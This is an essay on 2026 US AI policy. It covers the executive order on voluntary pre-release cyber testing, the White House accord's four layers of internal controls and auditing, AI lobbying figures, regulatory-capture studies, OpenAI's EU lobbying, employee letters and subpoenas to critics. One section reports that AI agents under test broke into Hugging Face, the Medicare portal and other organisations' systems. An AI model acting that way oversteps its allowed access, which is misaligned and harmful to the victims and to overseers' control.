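Its history is an example of a dispute among very few people. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft, which Politico published the next day, gave the government a 90-day window. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* quoted an industry adviser who attributed the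 delay to pushback from industry, including Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist. On 2 June Trump signed a new version without the planned ceremony. It shortened the window to about a month, a change reflected in the headline of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The order works in steps, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* sets out:

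1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and choose the score that makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its new model meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", a first group of outside users.
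4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits. The 30-day period comes before the partners get the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that general release usually comes later, so the real delay can be longer than a month.

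OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to share models with a Commerce Department centre for pre-release testing, and Google, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order*, which appears to be a copy of a press report. The order brought in more powerful agencies. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency among those with 60 days to design the framework.

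The consultant Alex Goryachev reported on his blog that the White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August (*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). The framework was still not public on 9 September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it and to develop it openly (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation). The coalition objected to a confidential process that would give the government priority access to frontier models.

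In the terms of the self-regulation model, the coalition could not observe *v*. An organisation deciding whether to campaign for a testing law needs to know how much testing already happens, and only the developers and the agencies knew. Such secrecy might reassure people who assume the arrangement is strict, or provoke people who assume the worst. Here it led to a public letter, which slightly widened the dispute.

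### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Trump signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six executives. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Nvidia mainly supplies chips to the others. No executive from Microsoft or Amazon, which had both signed the July 2023 commitments, was among the six.

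The companies promised four layers of control:

| Layer | What it does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent unintended access to other systems | The company |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and fixes faults | Company employees |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended | An outside body working with the company |
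| Board committee | Receives reports from the team and the auditor and oversees repairs | Independent committee of the company's board |

The external auditor is the accord's main addition to what many developers already did. But the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, so if the auditor finds a serious fault, the company's directors can accept the finding, dispute it or look for another auditor the next year. Auditing company accounts presents a similar problem, but the law licenses those auditors and makes them liable for some failures.

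Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. A company that falsely claimed in public to comply might still be sued for deceiving customers or investors, but the suit would penalize the false claim rather than the missing safeguard. The risk of such a suit would also give a cautious company a reason to say as little as possible about its compliance.

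CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration met the signatories on 3 December and announced deadlines. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, took part in its place. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they would put the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees was weaker, since each company "will aim to have" one meet by the end of January to review compliance. The deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise, but each company still decides what counts as a minimum standard.

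The selfish firm in the payoff model would cheat on such an agreement, and the accord has no penalty to stop it. The accord does call for the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards, which could help them notice when one falls behind. Such coordination also creates a legal difficulty, because competition law restricts agreements among rivals. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

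As a way to avert legislation, however, the accord benefits from most of the leading American developers having joined together, one of the features that mattered most in the survey experiments. A senator considering a testing bill can no longer point to a major American laboratory that has refused to promise outside audits.

### How national security limits who takes part

The administration presents AI largely as a contest with China, and Trump said on the day of the accord that the country should not "stifle" the technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, criticizes this kind of argument. It uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that technical leads disappear within months, that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and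 that poorly controlled models give hostile states and terrorists new tools. He thinks the belief survives because it suits technology companies, which want to avoid accountability, and politicians, who like a simple story.

Abiri was mostly concerned with whether safety rules exist at all, but the security argument also affects who can discuss them. If a computer scientist thinks a bill sets the threshold for dangerous models too high, she can read the bill, testify about it and criticize it in the press. If the threshold is in a proposed regulation, she can usually submit comments that the agency must consider. Under the June order, the tests that determine the cyber threshold are classified, so she would need a security clearance to see them. Most legislators would also have trouble following the dispute, because Congress concentrates its oversight of intelligence secrets in a few committees.

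In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and to report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Consultation lets these groups give their views but gives them no power to block a decision.

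The security argument can also enlarge a dispute. Before the June order, the same administration had played down AI safety, but evidence that models could help hackers persuaded it to involve agencies with their own experts and reasons to worry. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but criticised Trump for having dismantled the earlier arrangements. A developer that has to discuss its model with the National Security Agency faces a powerful participant in the dispute, but the agency's interests are narrower than the public's. It will care a great deal about cyberattacks but perhaps very little about a model that misleads its users.

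### Voluntary practice as a draft of the law

A more favourable reading is that governments use these agreements to learn how to write rules. An agency that has tested twenty models under a voluntary scheme will know which tests are useful and how long they take. If the legislature acts before the agency has this experience, it may write a bad test into law, where it is hard to change.

The accord says that "over time" it may make sense to put its measures into law. Crowell & Moring found much the same ideas in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes internal risk management and independent outside evaluation. Several states have passed laws that require transparency plans and incident reports, Illinois requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security,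 Early Government Access* (2026) that the voluntary framework in the June order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

The voluntary agreements have not stopped legislators from writing bills. On the day Trump signed the June order, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a discussion draft in the House whose first title dealt with frontier AI governance (Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). But bills can coexist with successful self-regulation for years. Three years after the first White House commitments, the federal government was still asking developers for voluntary promises, and the clearest examples of promises becoming law were in the states.

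The companies' general statements don't make clear whether they would support a testing law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in response to the June order that safety frameworks "should continue to be developed through democratic institutions", which a company could say whether it supported a testing law or opposed every specific version of one.

Defenders of private agreements also give practical reasons for confidentiality. If a test shows how a model can break into a hospital's computers, publishing the full result would help criminals until the hospital fixes the flaw. A developer may also refuse to let an agency examine an unreleased model if rivals could read the report. Because the testing is voluntary, a promise of secrecy may bring the government information it would otherwise never get.

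This is a good reason to keep some test results secret, at least for a time. It doesn't justify keeping secret how the process works, such as who may take part, what the developer agrees to, and what happens when the government and the developer disagree. Drug regulators protect manufacturers' trade secrets while publishing the standards a drug must meet. The September coalition asked for the framework, and a government could release most of that without revealing how any model performed. The classified cyber threshold is harder to release, because attackers might learn from it which abilities worry the government most.

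### Evidence that would separate delay from preparation

Companies may sign the same voluntary accord and hire the same auditor whether they want to avoid a law or prepare for one. Their motives are easier to tell apart when someone proposes making the commitments mandatory.

If a signatory already pays for an external audit, a law requiring the same audit would cost it little more and would also bind rivals that break their promises. A company that treats its promises as preparation for legislation should support such a bill, or at least propose wording for it. Opposing the bill would suggest that the company is using its promises to delay legislation, but only if the bill stayed close to those promises. A company might reasonably oppose a bill that added heavy liability or a duty to publish trade secrets.

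The self-regulation model also predicts that if developers make voluntary commitments to keep campaigners from mobilizing, they should offer more when a bill looks likely to pass and cut back once that threat has gone. If they act because they expect binding rules or value safety for its own sake, their effort should be steadier. For example, if Congress barred states from regulating AI and set no federal standard, a developer that then reduced its outside audits, with no change in the risks, would look very much like the firms in the model.

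Legislators' actions are also evidence of whether the accord delayed legislation or helped prepare for it. If a committee chair drops a testing bill and cites the accord, the accord has probably caused some delay, whatever the signatories intended. If the committee calls the new auditors as witnesses and copies their methods into a statute, it has used the voluntary period to prepare for legislation.

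It is unclear why the June order shortened the 90-day window in the earlier draft, since that draft was also voluntary and a developer could have ignored it. Someone with access to the president still objected to the 90 days, which would have had little point if the window were purely symbolic. Sacks and others may have feared that developers could not comfortably refuse a president, or that Congress would later make the 90 days compulsory. Either fear makes sense only if a voluntary arrangement can come to constrain developers. The objection succeeded in private, before the public had seen the draft.

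In early December the accord's first deadlines had not yet arrived. The auditors' names and any published account of their findings would be useful evidence, but a company could meet every date announced on 3 December without publishing either.

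## Lobbying out of public view

Voluntary promises may delay a bill, but legislators sometimes write one anyway. A developer can then try to change the text before many people have read it. Lobbyists do much of this work, either as company employees or through specialist firms that companies hire.

### What a lobbyist does for a developer

"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbyists mostly pick legislators who already agree with them and do some of their office's work for free. They supply analysis, political news and labour to a small staff that has far more subjects than it can master. Lobbying can therefore matter even if it never changes anyone's opinion, because legislators have time to act on only a few of their opinions, and free help makes some of those much easier to act on.

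Political news may be the most valuable thing a lobbyist provides to an AI developer. A lobbyist learns which committee will take up a bill, what its sponsor might give up and what the other side has asked for. A company that hears early that a committee is drafting an audit requirement can suggest wording then, rather than risk having to find the votes for an amendment later.

The wording can decide what a law does. Suppose a bill makes developers report any incident that "caused or could have caused" serious injury. If a lobbyist persuades the committee's staff to delete "or could have caused", developers would not have to report near misses, such as a model almost helping someone make a poison. The sponsor could still announce that the bill requires incident reports.

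Lobbyists also bring in the company's engineers, who explain what a test costs or how often it raises a false alarm. Most of this may be true and useful, but the company chooses which results to present. A former congressional staff member interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* thought that companies preferred to fight in the "technical weeds". They compared it to arguing about strategy with the military, which knows the statistics better and can always produce more.

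These tactics work best in what Culpepper called quiet politics, where few people are following the issue. Whoever accepts the deletion of the incident clause will have to explain it if reporters and parents' groups are watching, but otherwise only the people who asked for the deletion will notice. A lobbyist's free help is also worth more on an obscure bill, because universities, unions and newspapers will supply plenty of analysis of a well-known one.

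### What the disclosure forms leave out

US law requires companies and lobbying firms to report every quarter roughly how much they spent or earned, which topics and bills they worked on, who did the lobbying, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met or say what they asked for. Two companies that each spent half a million dollars lobbying on opposite sides of a testing bill could file almost identical forms. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a declared sum doesn't show that any decision changed.

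The topic listed in a lobbying filing sometimes indicates the company's position. OpenAI's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists antitrust protection for sharing information among competitors, a protection it presumably wants. But the same filing lists oversight of AI safety, which is too broad to indicate OpenAI's position.

The forms also omit people who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. They don't count as lobbyists, so a chief executive can usually call a senator without being named. The totals exclude grants to think tanks, most advertising and election spending.

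### Counting the lobbyists

The most quoted figure comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulating AI. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26 per cent of the 13,699 federal lobbyists, had lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2022.

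The total includes anyone with a single mention in the year, even people who spent most of 2025 on taxes or hospital payments. It also includes defence contractors, which have largely added AI to their existing lobbying on ships and weapons, according to Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying*. But the search misses anyone who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres. It also misses companies' work inside the bodies that run regional electricity markets, where a former chairman of the federal energy regulator represents a data-centre trade group.

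Many clients share lobbyists, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 6,110 such pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022, and 82 per cent of them involved companies or their trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), ahead of Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). The accounting-software company Intuit came fourth with 51, which suggests that little of this lobbying concerns frontier safety.

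Tanglis and O'Grady's count cannot establish their conclusion that the surge had "effectively throttled" federal regulation. AI lobbying was flat until 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, when legislators suddenly became interested in chatbots, so at least some of the lobbyists were probably responding to the threat of regulation. The corporate total also includes clients who disagree with one another. For example, a newspaper publisher and an AI developer may both hire lobbyists on the use of copyrighted text.

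### Counting the money

According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about 7.5 million dollars on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the figures to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

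The companies' own filings add up to only 5.79 million:

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Some of the topics listed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.15 million dollars | Export controls, competition policy, quantum computing |
| Anthropic | 2.11 million dollars | Export controls, children's online safety, electricity costs of data centres |
| OpenAI | 1.53 million dollars | Cybersecurity tests of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright |

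The topics come from Infobae and from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Infobae attributes the gap between the totals to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's. This difference is a reason for care when comparing Nvidia with the others, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total for the same three companies is larger. POGO may have added the amounts reported by outside lobbying firms. If so, it may have counted some money twice, since a company's own total should already include what it pays such firms.

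The older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent 5.9 million dollars in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first quarter, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). This spending is modest for companies of their size, and much smaller than what AI investors have pledged to super PACs. A competitor could easily match the spending but would need longer to build the same contacts.

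### Anthropic lobbies too

Anthropic has presented itself as the most safety-minded of the large developers, and it now spends more on federal lobbying than OpenAI. Its spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and that its lobbying topics included AI safety standards.

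This makes it hard to accept the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability (reported by Infobae). But the filings don't show how much Anthropic spent on lobbying for safety rules, and the company also had a business to protect. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. By early 2026 the two were fighting over how the military could use Anthropic's models in classified work, and administration officials were calling the company "woke". Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) linked the jump in spending to that fight, which was also in the courts.

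A company that has lost support in the White House has good reason to seek it in Congress. Schattschneider expected the losing side of a dispute to bring in more participants. A lobbyist who privately recruits a senator does this, but the dispute then involves more officials without necessarily involving more voters.

### Does this amount to regulatory capture?

Critics often describe the result as regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has steered regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). He was mainly thinking of established firms that use rules to keep competitors out, whereas people who study AI policy tend to worry more about rules being weak or absent.

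Wei and colleagues proposed a definition that requires the outcome to be against the public interest and to result from the industry's influence. Both are difficult to show. Their interviewees named fourteen different goals for AI regulation. And showing that a company caused an outcome requires knowing what would have happened if the company had not tried to influence policy.

For their study, they conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who follow AI policy. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on and which solutions they consider, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other answer. The interviewees' examples included workshops where companies explain which AI risks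 are serious, and voluntary safety policies that later become the starting point for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and industry influence over academic research in 10. Only three interviewees mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

Agenda-setting is very close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by confining decisions to safe matters, and a list of lobbying expenses would show little of it. But the figure of 15 out of 17 is a count of opinions. The interviewees chose from a list the researchers gave them, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its level of influence. The interviews also took place before most of the spending described above.

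In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

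Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected, but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Press coverage is a poor measure of how often AI companies lobby, because reporters write about lobbying when somebody tells them about it, and a successful private meeting may produce no story. The researchers' list of capture mechanisms also includes any lobbying, so an article about a company that lobbied for stricter tests would have counted. Two readers coded each article separately, and at first they had no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100 articles. They settled these differences by discussion, but the initial disagreement suggests that identifying capture is partly subjective.

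Birhane and colleagues said they had not measured how much capture occurs or what effect it has, but they still urged policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their catalogue shows what to look for, but the case for an emergency needs other evidence.

The third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), examined publicly available comments on proposed regulations. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length.

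Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources in their comments as companies did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Companies mostly cited websites. This does not fit one theory of regulatory capture, which holds that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as the companies did.

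Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. This doesn't rule out capture through private contact, and a company that meets regularly with an agency may see no point in writing a well-documented comment that its competitors can read. They also couldn't test whether the evidence in comments influenced regulation, because many of the proposals had not yet led to any. They mention a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

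To show that a company changed a law, a researcher would ideally have the draft from before the company's request, the request itself, the text afterwards, and some reason to think the text would otherwise have stayed the same. Interviews and news articles seldom provide any of these, but documents occasionally provide the first three.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper about the AI Act, then the European Union's draft law on artificial intelligence. The public learned about the paper in June 2023, when Billy Perrigo of Time magazine reported on it using documents he had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

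The draft law put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. The company objected in particular to an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the amendment might cover its models unintentionally. It wanted the amendment dropped and suggested that the law's separate duty to label AI-generated content would be enough.

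The final Act, adopted in 2024, gave OpenAI most of what it had asked for. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as in hiring or policing, and a chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because its writing could pass for a person's. The Act addresses such writing through labelling, much as OpenAI had suggested.

But the Act also contains a chapter on general-purpose models. Their developers must document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law normally identifies by the amount of computation used in training, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These duties apply whatever the customer does with the model, so they cover OpenAI's models even though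 the company kept them out of another category.

The paper may not have caused the first result, because the Commission's original 2021 proposal already sorted systems by use and other technology companies also wanted to keep it that way. OpenAI was defending the existing structure against an amendment, which is usually easier than getting something new. The amendment might well have failed even if OpenAI had not opposed it.

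OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after it sent the paper, and AI regulation went from a specialist subject to front-page news. The following June, the European Parliament added duties for the underlying models to its version of the law. Culpepper's theory would predict this timing, though legislators were also responding to a new product.

Private lobbying continued despite the publicity. Wei and colleagues heard that Cédric O, a former French minister who became an adviser to the AI company Mistral, had pushed for a provision that would have exempted the company. One interviewee also described efforts to raise the computation threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen the exemption for open-source models. The final law excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their models are among the most powerful.

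The paper embarrassed OpenAI mostly because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. Wei and colleagues described this as a common pattern, in which companies support regulation much more in public than in private. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views, and that both the law and the technology had changed a good deal since.

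### The need for expertise

OpenAI's reply raises the best defence of private lobbying, that legislators need information only developers can give them. A committee that wants to require a test for biological risks needs to know how long the test takes and whether it works on an unfinished model. Perhaps a few dozen people know, and most work for the companies the law would bind. A legislature that refused to talk to them would write worse laws. Wei and colleagues themselves called some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable".

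Lobbyists who offer policymakers expertise also have an interest in the outcome. One interviewee recalled former senior officials who testified before Congress after going to work for a cryptocurrency exchange. They offered helpful information mixed with claims that suited the company. A staff member who already understood the subject could tell the two apart, but would have needed the help least.

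Governments can reduce this dependence by hiring people who can run the tests themselves. Wei and colleagues recommended more funding for technical staff in government and for independent researchers. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough on their own. Officials can learn from disclosures how often a company met a senator without learning whether the company's claims were true.

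Lobbyists' requests also usually go beyond the subjects on which lawmakers need their expertise. A developer may be the only party that knows how often its filter blocks a harmless question, but it has no special knowledge of whether accident victims should be able to sue or how large a fine should be. A committee could handle the two kinds of advice differently, keeping a worrying test result confidential while still publishing every wording change a company proposed, along with the company's name.

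The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. In the European case, a reporter needed nine months and a freedom-of-information request to find out what OpenAI had asked for in a seven-page document. If the company had emailed the same document to a Senate office, a request for it under the US act would have failed.

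## How disputes over AI safety reach the public

The public learned what OpenAI had asked for in Brussels because a reporter requested the documents. Disputes over AI safety also become public when an employee speaks out, an accident harms somebody outside the company, or an advocacy group finds allies. Sometimes a developer that is losing an argument with a government takes its case to the press and the courts.

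### Employees who speak out

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story appeared. The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

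They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent body
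- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed

Under the last promise, an employee would complain privately first and go public only if that failed. Schattschneider expected a losing side to act in this order. An anonymous reporting channel can therefore suit a company, because the board may resolve a complaint before it reaches a newspaper.

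In July 2026, AI company employees published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch. Signing carried less risk than in 2024 because a company can't fire hundreds of engineers whom its competitors would like to hire as easily as it can fire one critic.

The companies' endorsement of the 2026 letter further lowered the risk of signing, but it also made the signatures weaker evidence of sincere belief than if signing had put people's jobs at risk. Employees and companies that agreed about the pace of development were now jointly addressing governments and competitors, whereas the 2024 signatories had been in dispute with their employers. A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did has good reason to join such an appeal, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei did in an essay that September.

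Employee pressure has worked when the company was free to give way. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares two protests at Google. Employees who objected to Project Maven, which used AI for military purposes, helped to end the company's involvement. Employee objections to Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, failed. The Nimbus contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, so managers could not have met the protesters' demands even if they had agreed with them. A company that expects staff protests can sign the same kind of contract in advance.

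### Incidents with outside victims

A developer can keep a worrying test result to itself, but it has much less control over what becomes public once its system has affected another organisation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

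| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's test incidents |
|---|---|---|
| When they happened | 11–13 July 2026 | From April 2026 |
| When they became public | 16 July | 30 July |
| Who disclosed them | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| Official inquiry | Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in September | An inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission covers Anthropic, OpenAI and others |

Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The attack was already public when OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. By contrast, more than three months passed between the earliest of Anthropic's incidents and the company's announcement, according to Anadolu Agency. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and Anthropic may not have noticed the intrusions at once, but the cases suggest that incidents become public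 sooner when the victim knows it has been attacked.

Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became news. The company may have wanted to speak before somebody else did, or may simply have finished its investigation. Either way, a public incident gives other developers a reason to search their own records.

The official inquiries are weaker evidence that disclosure prompts government action. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure can't have caused that inquiry. Hawley's inquiry is clearer evidence because it concerned the breach itself.

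Developers' agents also entered the Australian Medicare portal and, in Google's case, outside systems during tests. When an agent intrudes into a public health-insurance portal rather than a private company, the government is both the victim and the authority that can investigate, and it doesn't need the developer's permission to start an inquiry.

Outside experts also examined these incidents. In August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a report on the Hugging Face attack, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Legislators could then read an account that OpenAI had not written, although METR depended on the company for much of the evidence.

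### How advocacy groups find allies

Safety groups rarely have an incident to point to, so they need other ways to interest people, such as recruiting well-known supporters from opposing political camps. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They could agree on one sentence without agreeing on anything else, but a bill needs definitions, penalties and an enforcement agency, and such a coalition could split over any of these.

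Another way to draw public attention to AI safety is to campaign on more familiar issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and warnings about extinction ranked last in every demographic group. The researchers recommended campaigning on everyday concerns because they expected public attention to create demand for "structural measures" that would also reduce the larger risks.

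That last step is doubtful. Someone who joins a campaign because her son talks to a chatbot all night may be satisfied with age checks and parental controls, and she has no particular reason to stay for a debate about biological weapons. The strategy depends on what people do after their own problem has been solved, but the message test measured only what attracts them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

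Opponents who go public can also face legal demands from the developers they criticise. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas for documents to several nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. They included Encode, a small group that had worked on California's AI safety bill, and The Midas Project, which monitors whether AI companies keep their promises. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor.

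In October 2025 Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote publicly that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said it demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill and information about Elon Musk. He accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, described a similarly broad request.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk had coordinated them. Kwon also said that the company had commented on the California bill but had not opposed it.

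This explains the questions about funding reasonably well. A company has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a competitor is secretly paying for a campaign against it. The explanation works less well for messages about the California bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI could change its corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might endanger his career.

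Whatever OpenAI intended, a small organisation may need to hire lawyers and search years of messages to answer a broad subpoena. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, this raises the cost of organising, so developers can keep their opponents quiet with smaller concessions. But Calvin's post brought the dispute to people who had never heard of Encode. Subpoenas probably discourage groups that want to avoid publicity more than groups that already know how to attract it.

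### Data centres and people who don't fear catastrophe

Many Americans first encountered AI policy through a proposed data centre. Data Center Watch, a research project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of data-centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents worried mainly about noise, water, land and electricity bills, and it is easier to organise people around these concerns than around a distant catastrophe.

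Attempts to keep these data centre projects private may have provoked some of the anger. In Peculiar, Missouri, the developer of a planned data centre required local representatives to sign confidentiality agreements. According to Pi and colleagues, the agreements prevented them from sharing details of the project with their constituents. Residents who learn about a project late then object to the secrecy as well as the building.

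Local opposition to data centres can help the wider cause of AI safety by giving politicians a reason to take an interest in AI and by slowing the supply of computing power that developers need to train larger models. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, so that democracy could "catch up" with the technology. A national moratorium would slow the whole industry, whereas a refusal by one county mostly moves the building somewhere else.

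But developers can resolve many of the residents' complaints without making their models any safer. They can pay for their own power stations, use less water or compensate the neighbours. Politicians may then feel they have done enough about AI for now.

The new allies may also hold beliefs that make safety rules harder to explain. In *Seductive Salience*, an essay on AI politics, Anton Leicht observes that many critics of AI also doubt what it can do. They are more likely to believe that rich companies are wasting water on a useless product than that the product is dangerously capable. Somebody who thinks AI is a scam may vote against a data centre but see no point in testing whether a chatbot can help make a virus.

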